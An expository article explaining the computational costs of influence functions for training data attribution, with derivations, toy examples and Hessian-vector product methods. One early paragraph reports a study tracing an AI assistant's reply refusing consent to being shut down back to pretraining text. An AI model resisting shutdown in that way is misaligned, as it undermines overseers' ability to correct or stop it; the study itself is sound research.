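# Why classical influence functions are too expensive for tracing predictions back to training data

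## Tracing a prediction back to the training data

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a trained model's behaviour, such as the label an image classifier gives a photograph or the probability a language model gives a sentence. Engineers use it to debug errors, find mislabelled data and choose data for the next model. Influence functions, which are among the most widely studied tools for attribution, estimate how a prediction would change if one example were missing from the training data, without retraining the model. Nobody can evaluate the influence function formula exactly for a large neural network.

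In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) searched part of the pretraining text for the passages that most influenced an AI assistant's reply in a dialogue where it refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared little with the reply beyond words such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay.

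The standard unit of attribution is the single training example, but *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also lists methods that score individual tokens, groups of examples or whole datasets.

### Loss, gradient and query

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which form a vector $\theta$. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text, so text with a higher probability has a lower loss. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over all $n$ training examples small.

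The gradient of a loss is the vector of its first derivatives with respect to the model's parameters. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as one parameter increases. Every training example has its own gradient, called the per-example gradient, with one entry for each parameter.

The query is the prediction or behaviour to trace, expressed as a number $f(\theta)$ that depends on the parameters. Often it is the loss on one test example. It has to vary smoothly because the calculation uses its gradient. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces a language model's grammar back to its training sentences. The paper checks whether the model gives a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to its ungrammatical counterpart. Accuracy on such pairs doesn't work as a query because its gradient is zero except where it jumps between right and wrong,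 so the paper uses a smooth function of the difference between the two log-probabilities.

### One training run per example

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start by asking how a model's predictions would change if it had never had a particular training point. Leave-one-out retraining measures this change directly by removing the point, training the model again, and comparing the two models' predictions on the query. Doing this for all $n$ training points takes $n$ training runs on top of the original one.

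Statisticians met the same objection when their models were far smaller. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed to judge each data point by how far the fitted coefficients move without it, and conceded that this seems to call for $n + 1$ regressions. For linear regression, algebra removes the need. If $b$ holds the coefficients fitted to all the data and $b_{(-i)}$ those fitted without point $i$, then

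$$b - b_{(-i)} = \frac{(X^\top X)^{-1} x_i\, r_i}{1 - v_i}$$

where $X$ is the table of inputs, $x_i$ the inputs of point $i$, and $r_i$ its residual, the gap between the observed and the fitted value. The number $v_i$ is larger the more unusual the point's inputs are. Everything on the right comes from the single full fit. Cook tried the method on 16 years of employment data. The point with the largest residual, after scaling by its standard error, was 1956, yet 1951 and 1962 did far more to determine the coefficients. A badly fitted point and an influential one are different things.

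Neural networks have no such exact shortcut, and the computation needed for retraining grows quickly. The model that Dai and colleagues studied has about 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and 2,442,181 training sentences. One training run took a median of 23 hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor. At that rate, leave-one-out retraining for every sentence would take one H100 about 6,400 years. The team instead removed sentences in large groups, mostly 60,000 at a time, but still had to train 270 models, which took about 5,700 processor-hours. They judged the same check infeasible at a larger scale on their budget.

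A reliable leave-one-out measurement requires many runs per example rather than one, because training starts from random parameters and uses the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes an experiment with a small network and a dataset on concrete. The outputs varied so much between runs that removing one example looked almost the same as removing another. The correlation between estimated and actual effects was close to zero until the experimenters averaged over a very large number of runs.

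### The influence score

An influence function estimates the effect of deleting a training example $z$ by considering a small change to its weight in the training loss. It measures how fast the trained parameters change as that weight changes. Removing the example is equivalent to lowering its weight by $1/n$. This change is small when $n$ is large, so a linear extrapolation from the rate of change should be close to the actual effect of removal.

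The rate depends on the curvature of the training loss. Picture the loss as a landscape over the parameters, with the trained model at the bottom of a valley. In some directions the ground climbs steeply, and in others it stays almost flat. The Hessian $H$, the square matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, describes this shape in every direction at once. With $q$ for the gradient of the query and $g_z$ for the gradient of the loss on example $z$, both taken at the trained parameters $\theta$, the influence score is

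$$\mathcal{I}(z) = q^\top H^{-1} g_z, \qquad f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\mathcal{I}(z)$$

where $\theta_{-z}$ stands for the parameters that training would have reached without $z$. The next section derives the formula.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples cancel out, and $g_z$ is the contribution of one example. If that example is removed, the parameters shift until the gradients of the remaining examples cancel. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ converts the missing gradient into this shift, and a gradient of the same size produces a larger shift in directions where the loss is flatter. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points. Finally, $q$ converts the shift into a change in the query.

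A toy case with two parameters shows how much the inverse Hessian matters. Suppose the curvature is 10 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has the gradient (2, 0.1) and example B has (3, 0). Without the inverse Hessian, multiplying the gradients gives 2.1 for A and 3 for B, so B looks more important. With it, A scores 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 and B scores only 0.3. Most of A's score comes from the second parameter, where its gradient is small but the curvature is low.

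Koh and Liang saw the same effect in real data, with a logistic regression model (a simple linear classifier) that tells handwritten ones from sevens. Many of the training images that hurt the model's recognition of a test seven were themselves sevens, but ones that were very unlike the test image by this classifier's measure. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a seven seemed to help and every image of a one seemed to hurt.

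In linear regression, the influence score matches Cook's exact result except that it omits the divisor $1 - v_i$. The estimate is therefore very accurate for an ordinary point but too small for one with unusual inputs. When $v_i = 0.5$, it is half the true shift.

The literature uses two sign conventions for influence scores. Koh and Liang differentiate with respect to upweighting (giving the example more weight), and their score carries a minus sign. Later papers often report the effect of removing the example, which drops the minus sign; Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out the flip in a footnote to *Under the Influence*. Grosse and colleagues note that the two scores carry the same information to first order, since adding an example and removing it have equal and opposite effects. The printed formula does not always show which convention a paper uses. Park, Georgiev and colleagues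 (2023), in *TRAK*, describe their score as the effect of upweighting but print it without the minus sign.

The formula above is in removal form, and from here on a positive score means that removing the example raises the query's value. If the query is a loss, a positive score marks a helpful example, since the loss would be higher without it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, call such examples proponents and harmful ones opponents. The upweighting convention reverses the signs, so Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, correctly list a positive score on a test loss as a sign of harm. If the query is a probability instead of a loss, a positive score in removal form means the example was lowering the probability.

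Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of methods that a few bad data points cannot easily upset. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator, such as a mean, as a function of the whole data distribution and studied its first derivative, which describes how far the estimate moves when a small amount of contamination is added at one point. Cook and Weisberg (1982), in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, applied this to regression diagnostics, and Koh and Liang credit them with the formula for the effect of upweighting a data point. Cook (1986) objected that Hampel's construction relies on the true distribution behind the data, and suspected that for diagnostics it was "more of a hindrance than a help". Koh and Liang applied the method to deep learning in 2017, approximating the score from gradients and products of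 the Hessian with single vectors.

### The linear datamodeling score

Leave-one-out retraining takes too much compute and is too noisy to check these estimates routinely, so most researchers now compare methods by removing many examples at once. *Datamodels (2022)* introduced the task of predicting the outcome of training on random subsets of the data, and Park and colleagues turned it into a metric, the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw random subsets of a fixed size, train a model on each, and record its output on the query. The attribution method predicts each output by adding up the scores of the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, usually averaged over many queries.

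This invented case has four training examples, A, B, C and D. The query is a loss, which the method predicts will rise by 0.4 without A, 0.1 without B and 0.2 without D, and fall by 0.1 without C. Five models are each trained on two of the four examples.

| Kept | Left out | Predicted change in loss | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | B, C | 0.0 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
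| A, B | C, D | +0.1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| B, D | A, C | +0.3 | 3 | 2.6 | 4 |
| C, D | A, B | +0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| B, C | A, D | +0.6 | 5 | 3.4 | 5 |

The ranks differ by one place in four rows and agree in the fifth, so the squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's formula for $m$ subsets, $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (m(m^2-1))$, gives $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. A perfect ordering would score 1 and an unrelated one about 0. Because the attribution scores are in removal form, they are summed over the examples left out. With the opposite sign, they would be summed over the examples kept, as in Park and colleagues' definition.

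Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a stable figure, and the same models work for every query. That is still a lot of training, but the number of models does not grow with the size of the dataset.

A rank correlation ignores magnitude, so the score would still be 0.8 if every real change in the table were ten times larger. Adding up individual scores also hides any effect that depends on a combination of examples. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) construct a case with four groups of data, in which a model succeeds only if it has seen group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, all four groups get the same score, so every pair of groups gets the same prediction, but four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. The linear datamodeling score is undefined here because identical predictions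 cannot be ranked, even though each group's score is exactly right.

### Where the costs come from

The influence score avoids retraining, but it brings three costs of its own.

One difficulty is that the score needs the derivative of the trained parameters with respect to the data, and those parameters are themselves the solution to an inner optimisation problem. The formula obtains this derivative with little computation by assuming that training has reached the exact bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Neural networks rarely meet that condition, and the alternative is to differentiate through the training run.

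The curvature matrix, or Hessian, is another obstacle. It has one row and one column per parameter, so even for Dai and colleagues' small model it has about 4.5 quadrillion entries. Computing the influence score requires the inverse of this matrix.

The last is a gradient for every training example. The product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient is the same for all examples, so it needs to be calculated only once per query. But we then have to take the dot product of that vector with every $g_z$. For the same small model, that means 2.4 million gradients with 67 million entries each. Grosse and colleagues note that the usual practice is to recompute them all for every query.

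## Training as a problem inside a problem

A training example affects the model's prediction on a query only by changing the parameters that training reaches. The influence score is the derivative of the whole chain, from training data to parameters to prediction.

### Example weights as the outer variable

A dataset either contains an example or doesn't, and a derivative needs something that varies smoothly. So give each training example $z_i$ a weight $w_i$, and collect the $n$ weights in a vector $w$. Training with these weights means finding

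$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, L(z_i, \theta)$$

In the original run, every weight is 1. Setting $w_i$ to 0 removes $z_i$. The divisor stays at $n$ after a removal, but a constant factor doesn't move the minimum.

The query is now a function of the weights, $F(w) = f(\theta^*(w))$. This makes attribution a bi-level problem. The inner problem is to train the model, which gives $\theta^*(w)$, and the outer problem is to find how $F$ depends on $w$ through that solution. Evaluating $F$ at a new $w$ by brute force means training the model again.

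The weight vector can describe more than single removals. In *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) also use it for leaving out any $k$ points ($k$ zeros, the rest ones) and for the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the old one with replacement (whole-number weights that add up to $n$). They approximate $\theta^*(w)$ with a single linear function of $w$, built from one trained model, and use it for all these cases. Statisticians call this approximation the infinitesimal jackknife. An influence function is its coefficient on one example's weight.

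In many bi-level problems, the outer problem is also a minimisation. *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (Ivanova and Ablin, 2023) looks for the weights that give the lowest loss on a separate test set, and *BLADE* (2026) frames data selection for language models the same way. Attribution needs only the derivative of $F$ at the point where all the weights are 1.

### Deriving the influence function

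For a neural network, $\theta^*(w)$ has no formula to differentiate. But it minimizes the weighted loss, so the gradient of that loss is zero there. Implicit differentiation uses this condition to get the derivative of $\theta^*(w)$ with respect to $w$.

**Write the condition.** For every $w$ close to the original weights,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, \nabla L(z_i, \theta^*(w)) = 0$$

With $p$ parameters, this is a set of $p$ equations. The left side stays at zero as the weights vary, so its derivative with respect to any weight is also zero.

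**Differentiate with respect to one weight, $w_j$.** This weight enters the sum in two ways. It multiplies the gradient of example $j$ directly, and it also moves $\theta^*$, which appears in the gradients of all $n$ examples. The product rule and the chain rule give one term for each. With every weight at 1,

$$\frac{1}{n}\, g_j + H\, \frac{d\theta^*}{dw_j} = 0$$

where $g_j$ is the per-example gradient of $z_j$ and $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss.

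**Solve the linear system.** The unknown is the vector $d\theta^*/dw_j$, and the Hessian multiplies it. Undoing that multiplication brings in the inverse:

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dw_j} = -\frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1} g_j$$

**Apply the chain rule to the query.** Multiplying by the query's gradient $q$ gives

$$\frac{dF}{dw_j} = -\frac{1}{n}\, q^\top H^{-1} g_j$$

Removing the example changes $w_j$ by $-1$, so the estimated change in the query is $\frac{1}{n} q^\top H^{-1} g_j$, which is the influence score divided by $n$.

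The Hessian $H$ appears because moving the parameters changes the gradient of every example, and $H$ is the average rate of that change. With one parameter, dividing by the curvature gives the movement. With $p$ parameters, moving one also changes the slope along the others, so the $p$ equations have to be solved together.

### Three numbers by hand

The simplest useful example is a model with one parameter, $\theta$, fit to the values 1, 2 and 6 with half squared error, $L(x, \theta) = \frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. The total loss is lowest at the mean, $\theta = 3$. There, the three gradients $\theta - x$ are 2, 1 and $-3$, which add up to zero, as they must at a minimum. Each example has a second derivative of 1, so $H = 1$.

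If we remove the 6, the predicted shift is $\frac{1}{3} \times 1 \times (-3) = -1$, which would bring $\theta$ down to 2. The mean of the remaining points, 1 and 2, is 1.5, so the actual shift is $-1.5$.

With weight $w$ on the 6, the exact solution is $\theta^*(w) = (3 + 6w)/(2 + w)$, and its slope is $9/(2 + w)^2$. The slope is 1 at $w = 1$, where the influence function is evaluated, but rises to 2.25 at $w = 0$, so a straight line drawn from $w = 1$ underestimates how much $\theta^*$ changes when the 6 is removed.

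The same shortfall affects every mean. Removing a value $x$ from $n$ values shifts their mean $\theta$ by $(\theta - x)/(n - 1)$, while the influence estimate is $(\theta - x)/n$. The true shift is therefore $n/(n-1)$ times the estimate, a factor of $3/2$ here and 1.001 with a thousand values. The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the full dataset. The three examples have a total curvature of 3, which gives $-3/3 = -1$. Removing the 6 reduces the curvature to 2, so the true shift is $-3/2 = -1.5$. Dividing the estimate by $1 - 1/n$ corrects it. This is Cook's divisor $1 - v_i$ from linear regression, since each point in a mean has $v_i = 1/n$.

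The query is the loss at a test value of 2. It starts at $\frac{1}{2}(3 - 2)^2 = 0.5$, with a gradient of $q = 1$.

| Value removed | Predicted shift in $\theta$ | True shift | Predicted change in test loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.67 | +1 | +0.67 | +1.5 |
| 2 | +0.33 | +0.5 | +0.33 | +0.625 |
| 6 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.375 |

For the 6, the estimated change is too small for the parameter and too large for the loss. It would take the test loss from 0.5 to $-0.5$, but a squared error can't be negative. The error in the loss comes from the chain rule, which treats the test loss as a straight line with its slope at $\theta = 3$. The actual curve flattens as $\theta$ decreases, reaches its minimum at $\theta = 2$ and rises again before 1.5. Putting the predicted parameter, 2, into the actual test loss would give a change of $-0.5$, which is closer to the truth. The three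 estimates still have the right signs and put the examples in the right order.

Removing several examples makes the shortfall worse. The influence estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, so removing both 1 and 2 should raise the mean by $0.67 + 0.33 = 1$. The mean actually rises by 3, because only the 6 remains.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) compares two ways of repairing this. One is a Newton step, which fits a quadratic to the loss on the remaining examples and moves to its minimum. Because it uses only the curvature of those examples, it is exact for the mean, but it needs a new inverse for every new set of removals. The paper's own method corrects the estimate for each example separately and adds up the results. For a mean, it multiplies each estimate by $n/(n-1)$, so removing 1 and 2 together would give $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, which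 is better than 1 but still half the true shift. For logistic regression, it divides each estimate by $1 - h_i$, where $h_i$ corresponds to Cook's $v_i$ and takes one extra product with $H^{-1}$ to compute.

In linear regression the $v_i$ add up to the number of coefficients, $p$, so their average is $p/n$. The correction therefore depends on the number of examples per parameter, and it can matter even when the dataset is large. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this with logistic regression on five classification tasks with images, text and audio, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data and refitting. Plain influence estimates were typically too small, while the rescaled ones were close to the refitted results. On a dataset with 2,048 features and 1,800 examples, the plain estimates became accurate only under strong regularisation (a penalty on large parameters).

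Theoretical guarantees are stronger when the number of parameters stays fixed and the data grow. Giordano and colleagues prove that, for smooth and well-behaved losses, the approximation's error when leaving out any fixed number of points shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. If the largest gradient also stays bounded, the error shrinks as $1/n^2$, the same rate as the gap for the mean, $1/(n-1) - 1/n = 1/(n(n-1))$.

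### Why the query goes first

The expression $q^\top H^{-1} g_j$ gives the same number whichever product comes first, but the amount of work is very different.

Starting from the training side means solving $H u_j = g_j$ for each example. The solution is that example's whole effect on the parameters, up to the factor $1/n$, and a dot product with $q$ turns it into a score. Ranking a training set this way takes one linear system per example. Starting from the query means solving

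$$H s = q$$

once. The score of every example is then the dot product $s^\top g_j$. This works because the Hessian is symmetric, so $q^\top H^{-1}$ is the same vector as $H^{-1} q$ laid on its side.

In the earlier toy case with curvatures 10 and 0.1 and a query gradient of (1, 1), the solution is $s = (0.1, 10)$. Its dot products with the gradients (2, 0.1) and (3, 0) are the scores, 1.2 and 0.3. Scoring a third example would require no further division by the curvature.

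In the grammar study by Dai and colleagues, starting from the five queries would mean solving five linear systems, while starting from the training examples would mean solving about 2.4 million. Each system may take an iterative solver thousands of steps, so only the first option is realistic. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same imbalance, and points out that in practice there is often no fixed list of queries, because someone notices a behaviour and then wants to trace it.

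Grosse and colleagues count this ordering among the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining. Retraining can only go from a changed dataset to a changed model, so each change to the data needs its own run. Influence functions can also start from the query, which requires solving the linear system only once and reusing the solution for every training example.

Solving for the training side first is better when there are few training documents and many outputs, for instance when someone wants to know how a single document affected thousands of outputs. One solution $u_j$ then covers all of them. If the model is small enough to store the inverse Hessian, or a factorisation of the Hessian that does the same job, either order may be practical. Giordano and colleagues work in that setting, where each new weight vector takes only about one matrix-vector product.

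### What the derivation assumes

The derivation relies on a converged model, a unique minimum and an invertible Hessian.

Convergence makes the gradient zero in the opening condition. If training stops early, the examples' gradients don't cancel, and the final parameters are not $\theta^*(w)$ for the original weights.

$\theta^*(w)$ is a function only if the minimum is *unique*. If several sets of parameters minimise the loss equally well, the effect of changing a weight depends on which set training finds. *Concept Influence* (2026), a paper on attribution, still lists a unique global minimum as the usual assumption behind the method.

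*Invertibility* is what gives the linear system exactly one solution. To see it fail, fit the values 1, 2 and 6 again, but write the prediction as the sum of two parameters, $a + b$. Every pair that adds up to 3 is now a minimum, and the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has no inverse. When the 6 goes, the linear system requires $a$ and $b$ to fall by 1 in total but leaves open how they share the fall. A query that depends only on $a + b$ still has a definite answer. A query about $a$ alone has none. Adding a small penalty on $a^2 + b^2$ to the loss settles the matter: it puts a positive number on the diagonal of the Hessian, which makes the matrix invertible and the minimum unique.

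Koh and Liang assume a strictly convex loss, a bowl whose Hessian has positive curvature in every direction, which guarantees both a unique minimum and an invertible Hessian. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) proves that a weaker condition is enough. If the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible at some point, then after a small enough change in the weights there is exactly one zero-gradient point nearby, and it moves at the rate the influence function gives. The loss can therefore have many minima, as long as the Hessian is invertible at the one the model has reached.

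Under the weaker assumption, the formula describes only how the bottom of this valley moves, and nothing guarantees that a model retrained from scratch would end up in the same valley. Neural networks fit all three assumptions poorly, and only retraining experiments can show how much that matters.

### The same structure in hyperparameter optimisation

Hyperparameters are settings that training does not adjust, such as the strength of a penalty on large parameters. Choosing them well is also a bi-level problem. In *Hyperparameter optimization with approximate gradient*, Pedregosa (2016) defines the inner problem as fitting the parameters to the training data under such a penalty, and the outer problem as finding the penalty strength that minimizes loss on held-out data.

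The derivation carries over almost unchanged to penalty tuning. Adding a penalty of $\frac{c}{2}\theta^2$ to the average loss in the three-number example changes the condition at the minimum to $(\theta - 3) + c\theta = 0$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ gives $(1 + c)\frac{d\theta}{dc} + \theta = 0$, so at $c = 0$, where $\theta = 3$, the parameter falls at a rate of 3 per unit of $c$. The factor $1 + c$ is again the Hessian. The other term is now the gradient of the penalty per unit of strength, instead of the gradient of one training example used in attribution.

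Implicit differentiation has been used to tune hyperparameters for longer than it has been used for attribution in deep learning. Pedregosa traces it to work from 1996 on setting the regularisation of neural networks. It also scales to large numbers of hyperparameters, because researchers solve for the outer gradient first, as in attribution. In *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019) gave each parameter of the image classifier AlexNet its own penalty strength, which made more than 50 million hyperparameters. Each update required only one approximate solution of the linear system for all of them. To test the optimiser's power, they tuned these hyperparameters on a very small validation set, and the model reached 100% accuracy on that set but did much worse on the test images.

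Example weights are also hyperparameters, one for each training example, and Ivanova and Ablin found that learning them can go wrong when the inner problem is not solved exactly. Their toy dataset has two clusters of points that follow different linear rules, and the test data come from only one of them. When they solved the inner problem exactly before each update of the example weights, the irrelevant cluster's weights fell close to zero and the relevant points kept nearly equal weights. For a large model, this would mean retraining from scratch at every update, so the usual shortcut updates the parameters and example weights together, applying the same derivative formula at parameters that have not reached the minimum. On the toy data, the shortcut left only a few points with any weight and produced a worse model.

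Hyperparameter optimisers can nevertheless tolerate some error if they control it. Pedregosa's algorithm solves both the inner problem and the linear system only to a chosen tolerance, and he proves that the error in the resulting gradient is at most proportional to that tolerance. If the tolerances shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite, the hyperparameters still converge to a point where the outer loss has no downhill direction. Later steps can correct early errors, but attribution usually computes its derivative only once, so any error carries over into the scores. Wang and colleagues note that optimisers for training networks often do better with a fast, rough approximation of curvature than with a precise one, but argue that attribution justifies using more computation to improve accuracy.

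### Two routes through the inner problem

Work on hyperparameters also offers a method that doesn't rely on the condition at the minimum. Each training step is a differentiable function of the parameters before it, so the chain rule can be applied through the sequence of steps. This method is called unrolling, though Pedregosa calls it iterative differentiation. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) compares it with implicit differentiation and classifies Koh and Liang's influence functions as implicit.

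Implicit differentiation needs only the final parameters, but they must be at a minimum, and it leaves a linear system to solve. Unrolling works even if the run stopped early or has many possible endpoints. However, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that it normally requires keeping the parameters from every training step in memory.

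Lorraine and colleagues prove that unrolling gradient descent from a minimum gives the implicit derivative in the limit of many steps, provided that each step shrinks small disturbances to the parameters. Unlike unrolling, however, implicit differentiation cannot detect the effect of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, because changing the learning rate does not move the minimum. It also cannot distinguish an example that the model saw on the first day of training from one that it saw on the last, whereas unrolling can.

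## What second and higher derivatives cost

Implicit differentiation reduces attribution to one linear system per query, $Hs = q$. The textbook solution is to write out the Hessian $H$ and invert it. That works for a model with a few thousand parameters, but storage grows with the square of the parameter count and computation with the cube.

### Writing out the full Hessian

The Hessian of the average loss is an average of $n$ matrices, one for each training example, each with $p^2$ entries, where $p$ is the number of model parameters. Adding them takes on the order of $np^2$ operations and inverting the result takes on the order of $p^3$, so Koh and Liang put the total at $O(np^2 + p^3)$. Inversion is the larger term when the model has more parameters than training examples. For the grammar model that Dai and colleagues studied, the inversion term is about 27 times larger than the addition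 term.

| Model | Parameters | Hessian entries | Storage | Operations to invert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier for handwritten digits | 7,840 | 61 million | 246 megabytes (4 bytes each) | $5 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Smallest GPT-2 | 124 million | $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ | 61.5 petabytes (4 bytes each) | $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 8-billion-parameter language model | 8 billion | $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 128 exabytes (2 bytes each) | $5.1 \times 10^{29}$ |

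One H100 processor performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second at best. At that speed, inverting the Hessian would take under a millisecond for the digit classifier, 60 years for GPT-2 and 16 million years for the largest model. Because the Hessian is symmetric, storing half of it is enough, but for the largest model that only reduces the storage from 128 exabytes to 64, which is still impractical.

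Researchers therefore compute exact Hessians only for tiny networks. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) computes the exact Hessian of a digit classifier with about 3,000 parameters and uses it to check the paper's approximations.

### Hessian-vector products

Solving the system doesn't require the matrix itself. Iterative solvers need only the Hessian-vector product $Hv$, for one vector $v$ at a time. This product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to compute it exactly for about the cost of a gradient. In current software it usually takes three steps:

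1. Compute the gradient $g(\theta)$, and keep a record of the calculation so that the software can differentiate it again.
2. Multiply the gradient by $v$, which stays constant, to get a single number, $\phi(\theta) = g(\theta)^\top v$.
3. Differentiate $\phi$ with respect to every parameter. Entry $i$ of the result is $\sum_j \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i \partial\theta_j} v_j$, which is entry $i$ of $Hv$.

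Take a network with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, that outputs their product $ab$ and should output 4. Its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(ab - 4)^2$, with the gradient $((ab-4)b,\ (ab-4)a)$. For $v = (1, 2)$, step 2 gives $\phi = (ab-4)(b + 2a)$. At $a = b = 1$, the two derivatives of $\phi$ are $-3$ and $0$. The full Hessian at that point is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying it by $(1, 2)$ also gives $(-3, 0)$.

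Pearlmutter's derivation differentiates each line of the gradient calculation in the direction $v$, and he credits Werbos with finding the inner-product version in 1988. Both versions need little computation because backpropagation finds all $p$ derivatives of a single number with a small multiple of the work needed to compute that number. Computing $\phi$ takes about as much work as computing one gradient, so computing its derivatives takes a small multiple of that. Writing out the full Hessian this way would take $p$ Hessian-vector products, one for each column.

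*How to compute Hessian-vector products?* (Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues, ICLR Blogposts, 2024) reports timings for an image classifier and two transformers. In JAX, a Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the transformers, possibly because the PyTorch functions used were still at an early stage. The product also used two to three times as much memory as a gradient, because backpropagation has to store the intermediate values of the calculation it differentiates, which now includes a backward pass as well as a forward one.

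Schioppa and colleagues considered memory the main obstacle to using influence functions on large models. Limited memory forced the usual solver to estimate the Hessian from a single training example at each step, making the result less accurate. Using the whole training set avoids that sampling error, but then each Hessian-vector product takes as much computation as several passes over the data.

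Attribution requires multiplying a vector by the inverse of the Hessian, but a Hessian-vector product only multiplies it by the Hessian itself. *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (Rahimi, 2026) gives an exact algorithm for the inverse product whose time and storage grow only linearly with the number of layers. The algorithm suits networks with many narrow layers, but the layers of large language models are thousands of units wide.

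### Attention kernels and distributed training

The three steps work only if the software can differentiate its own gradient calculation. Much of the code that makes large language models fast can't do this.

Attention lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. It compares every token with every other, so a text of $N$ tokens produces an $N \times N$ matrix. FlashAttention, a widely used GPU routine, computes attention and its gradient in small blocks and never writes the full matrix to the GPU's main memory. But *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) points out that FlashAttention does not support differentiating this gradient to get second derivatives.

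The fallback is ordinary PyTorch code, which stores the full matrices. Givans and colleagues tested it on one attention layer from the smallest GPT-2 with a batch of four texts, and it ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU at 8,192 tokens per text. The layer runs 12 attention calculations in parallel for each text, so one set of matrices has $4 \times 12 \times 8{,}192^2$, or about 3.2 billion, entries. At 4 bytes per entry, one set takes 13 gigabytes, and the calculation needs several.

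The routine that Givans and colleagues released in September 2026 removes this limit. It computes the exact second pass in blocks and reached 262,144 tokens on the same GPU. On ten complete models, it made second-order calculations 1.6 to 3.8 times faster than the best exact alternative and allowed texts two to eight times longer.

Second derivatives are also difficult to compute for models too large for one GPU. PyTorch's standard tool for training these models, Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), splits the parameters across many GPUs. According to the software documentation page *Why HVP, not full H*, FSDP combines the gradients outside the record that PyTorch uses for differentiation, which breaks the second backward pass. *HessFormer* (2025) still described Hessian-vector methods as limited to a single GPU, and introduced a package that spreads the work over several GPUs in one machine.

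Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, avoid the second differentiation. They move the parameters a small distance $\varepsilon$ along $v$ in each direction and compare the gradients:

$$Hv \approx \frac{g(\theta + \varepsilon v) - g(\theta - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

This method takes two ordinary gradient calculations, which FSDP can handle. It has been applied to models with up to 100 billion parameters. On a 32-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs, one Hessian-vector product took 22 seconds for a batch of 80 texts. HessFormer took 90 seconds for a batch of 32.

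The result is less accurate, and Pearlmutter had developed his exact method to avoid this kind of approximation. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the gradient doesn't change linearly between the two points, and if it is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference between the two gradients. With the best choice of $\varepsilon$, Granziol and Juarev expect errors of around $10^{-5}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-2}$ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. The larger error may not matter in directions of high curvature, but an influence score divides by the curvature, which magnifies errors in the flattest directions.

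### Singular Hessians, the Gauss-Newton matrix and damping

Even with unlimited storage, the Hessian of a neural network often has no usable inverse. As in the earlier example with the sum $a + b$, different weights can give the same output. The two-weight network reaches its minimum loss wherever $ab = 4$, so its Hessian there is singular, meaning it has no inverse. Large networks have many such flat directions, along which the weights can change without changing the loss.

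Before training reaches a minimum, some curvatures can also be negative. At $a = b = 1$ the Hessian has eigenvalues 3 and $-1$, with the negative one in the direction $(1, 1)$, where both weights grow together. If the query and a training example both have the gradient $(1, 1)$, a training step on the example also lowers the query's loss, so the example should be scored as helpful. But dividing by the curvature of $-1$ gives a score of $-2$, which marks it as harmful.

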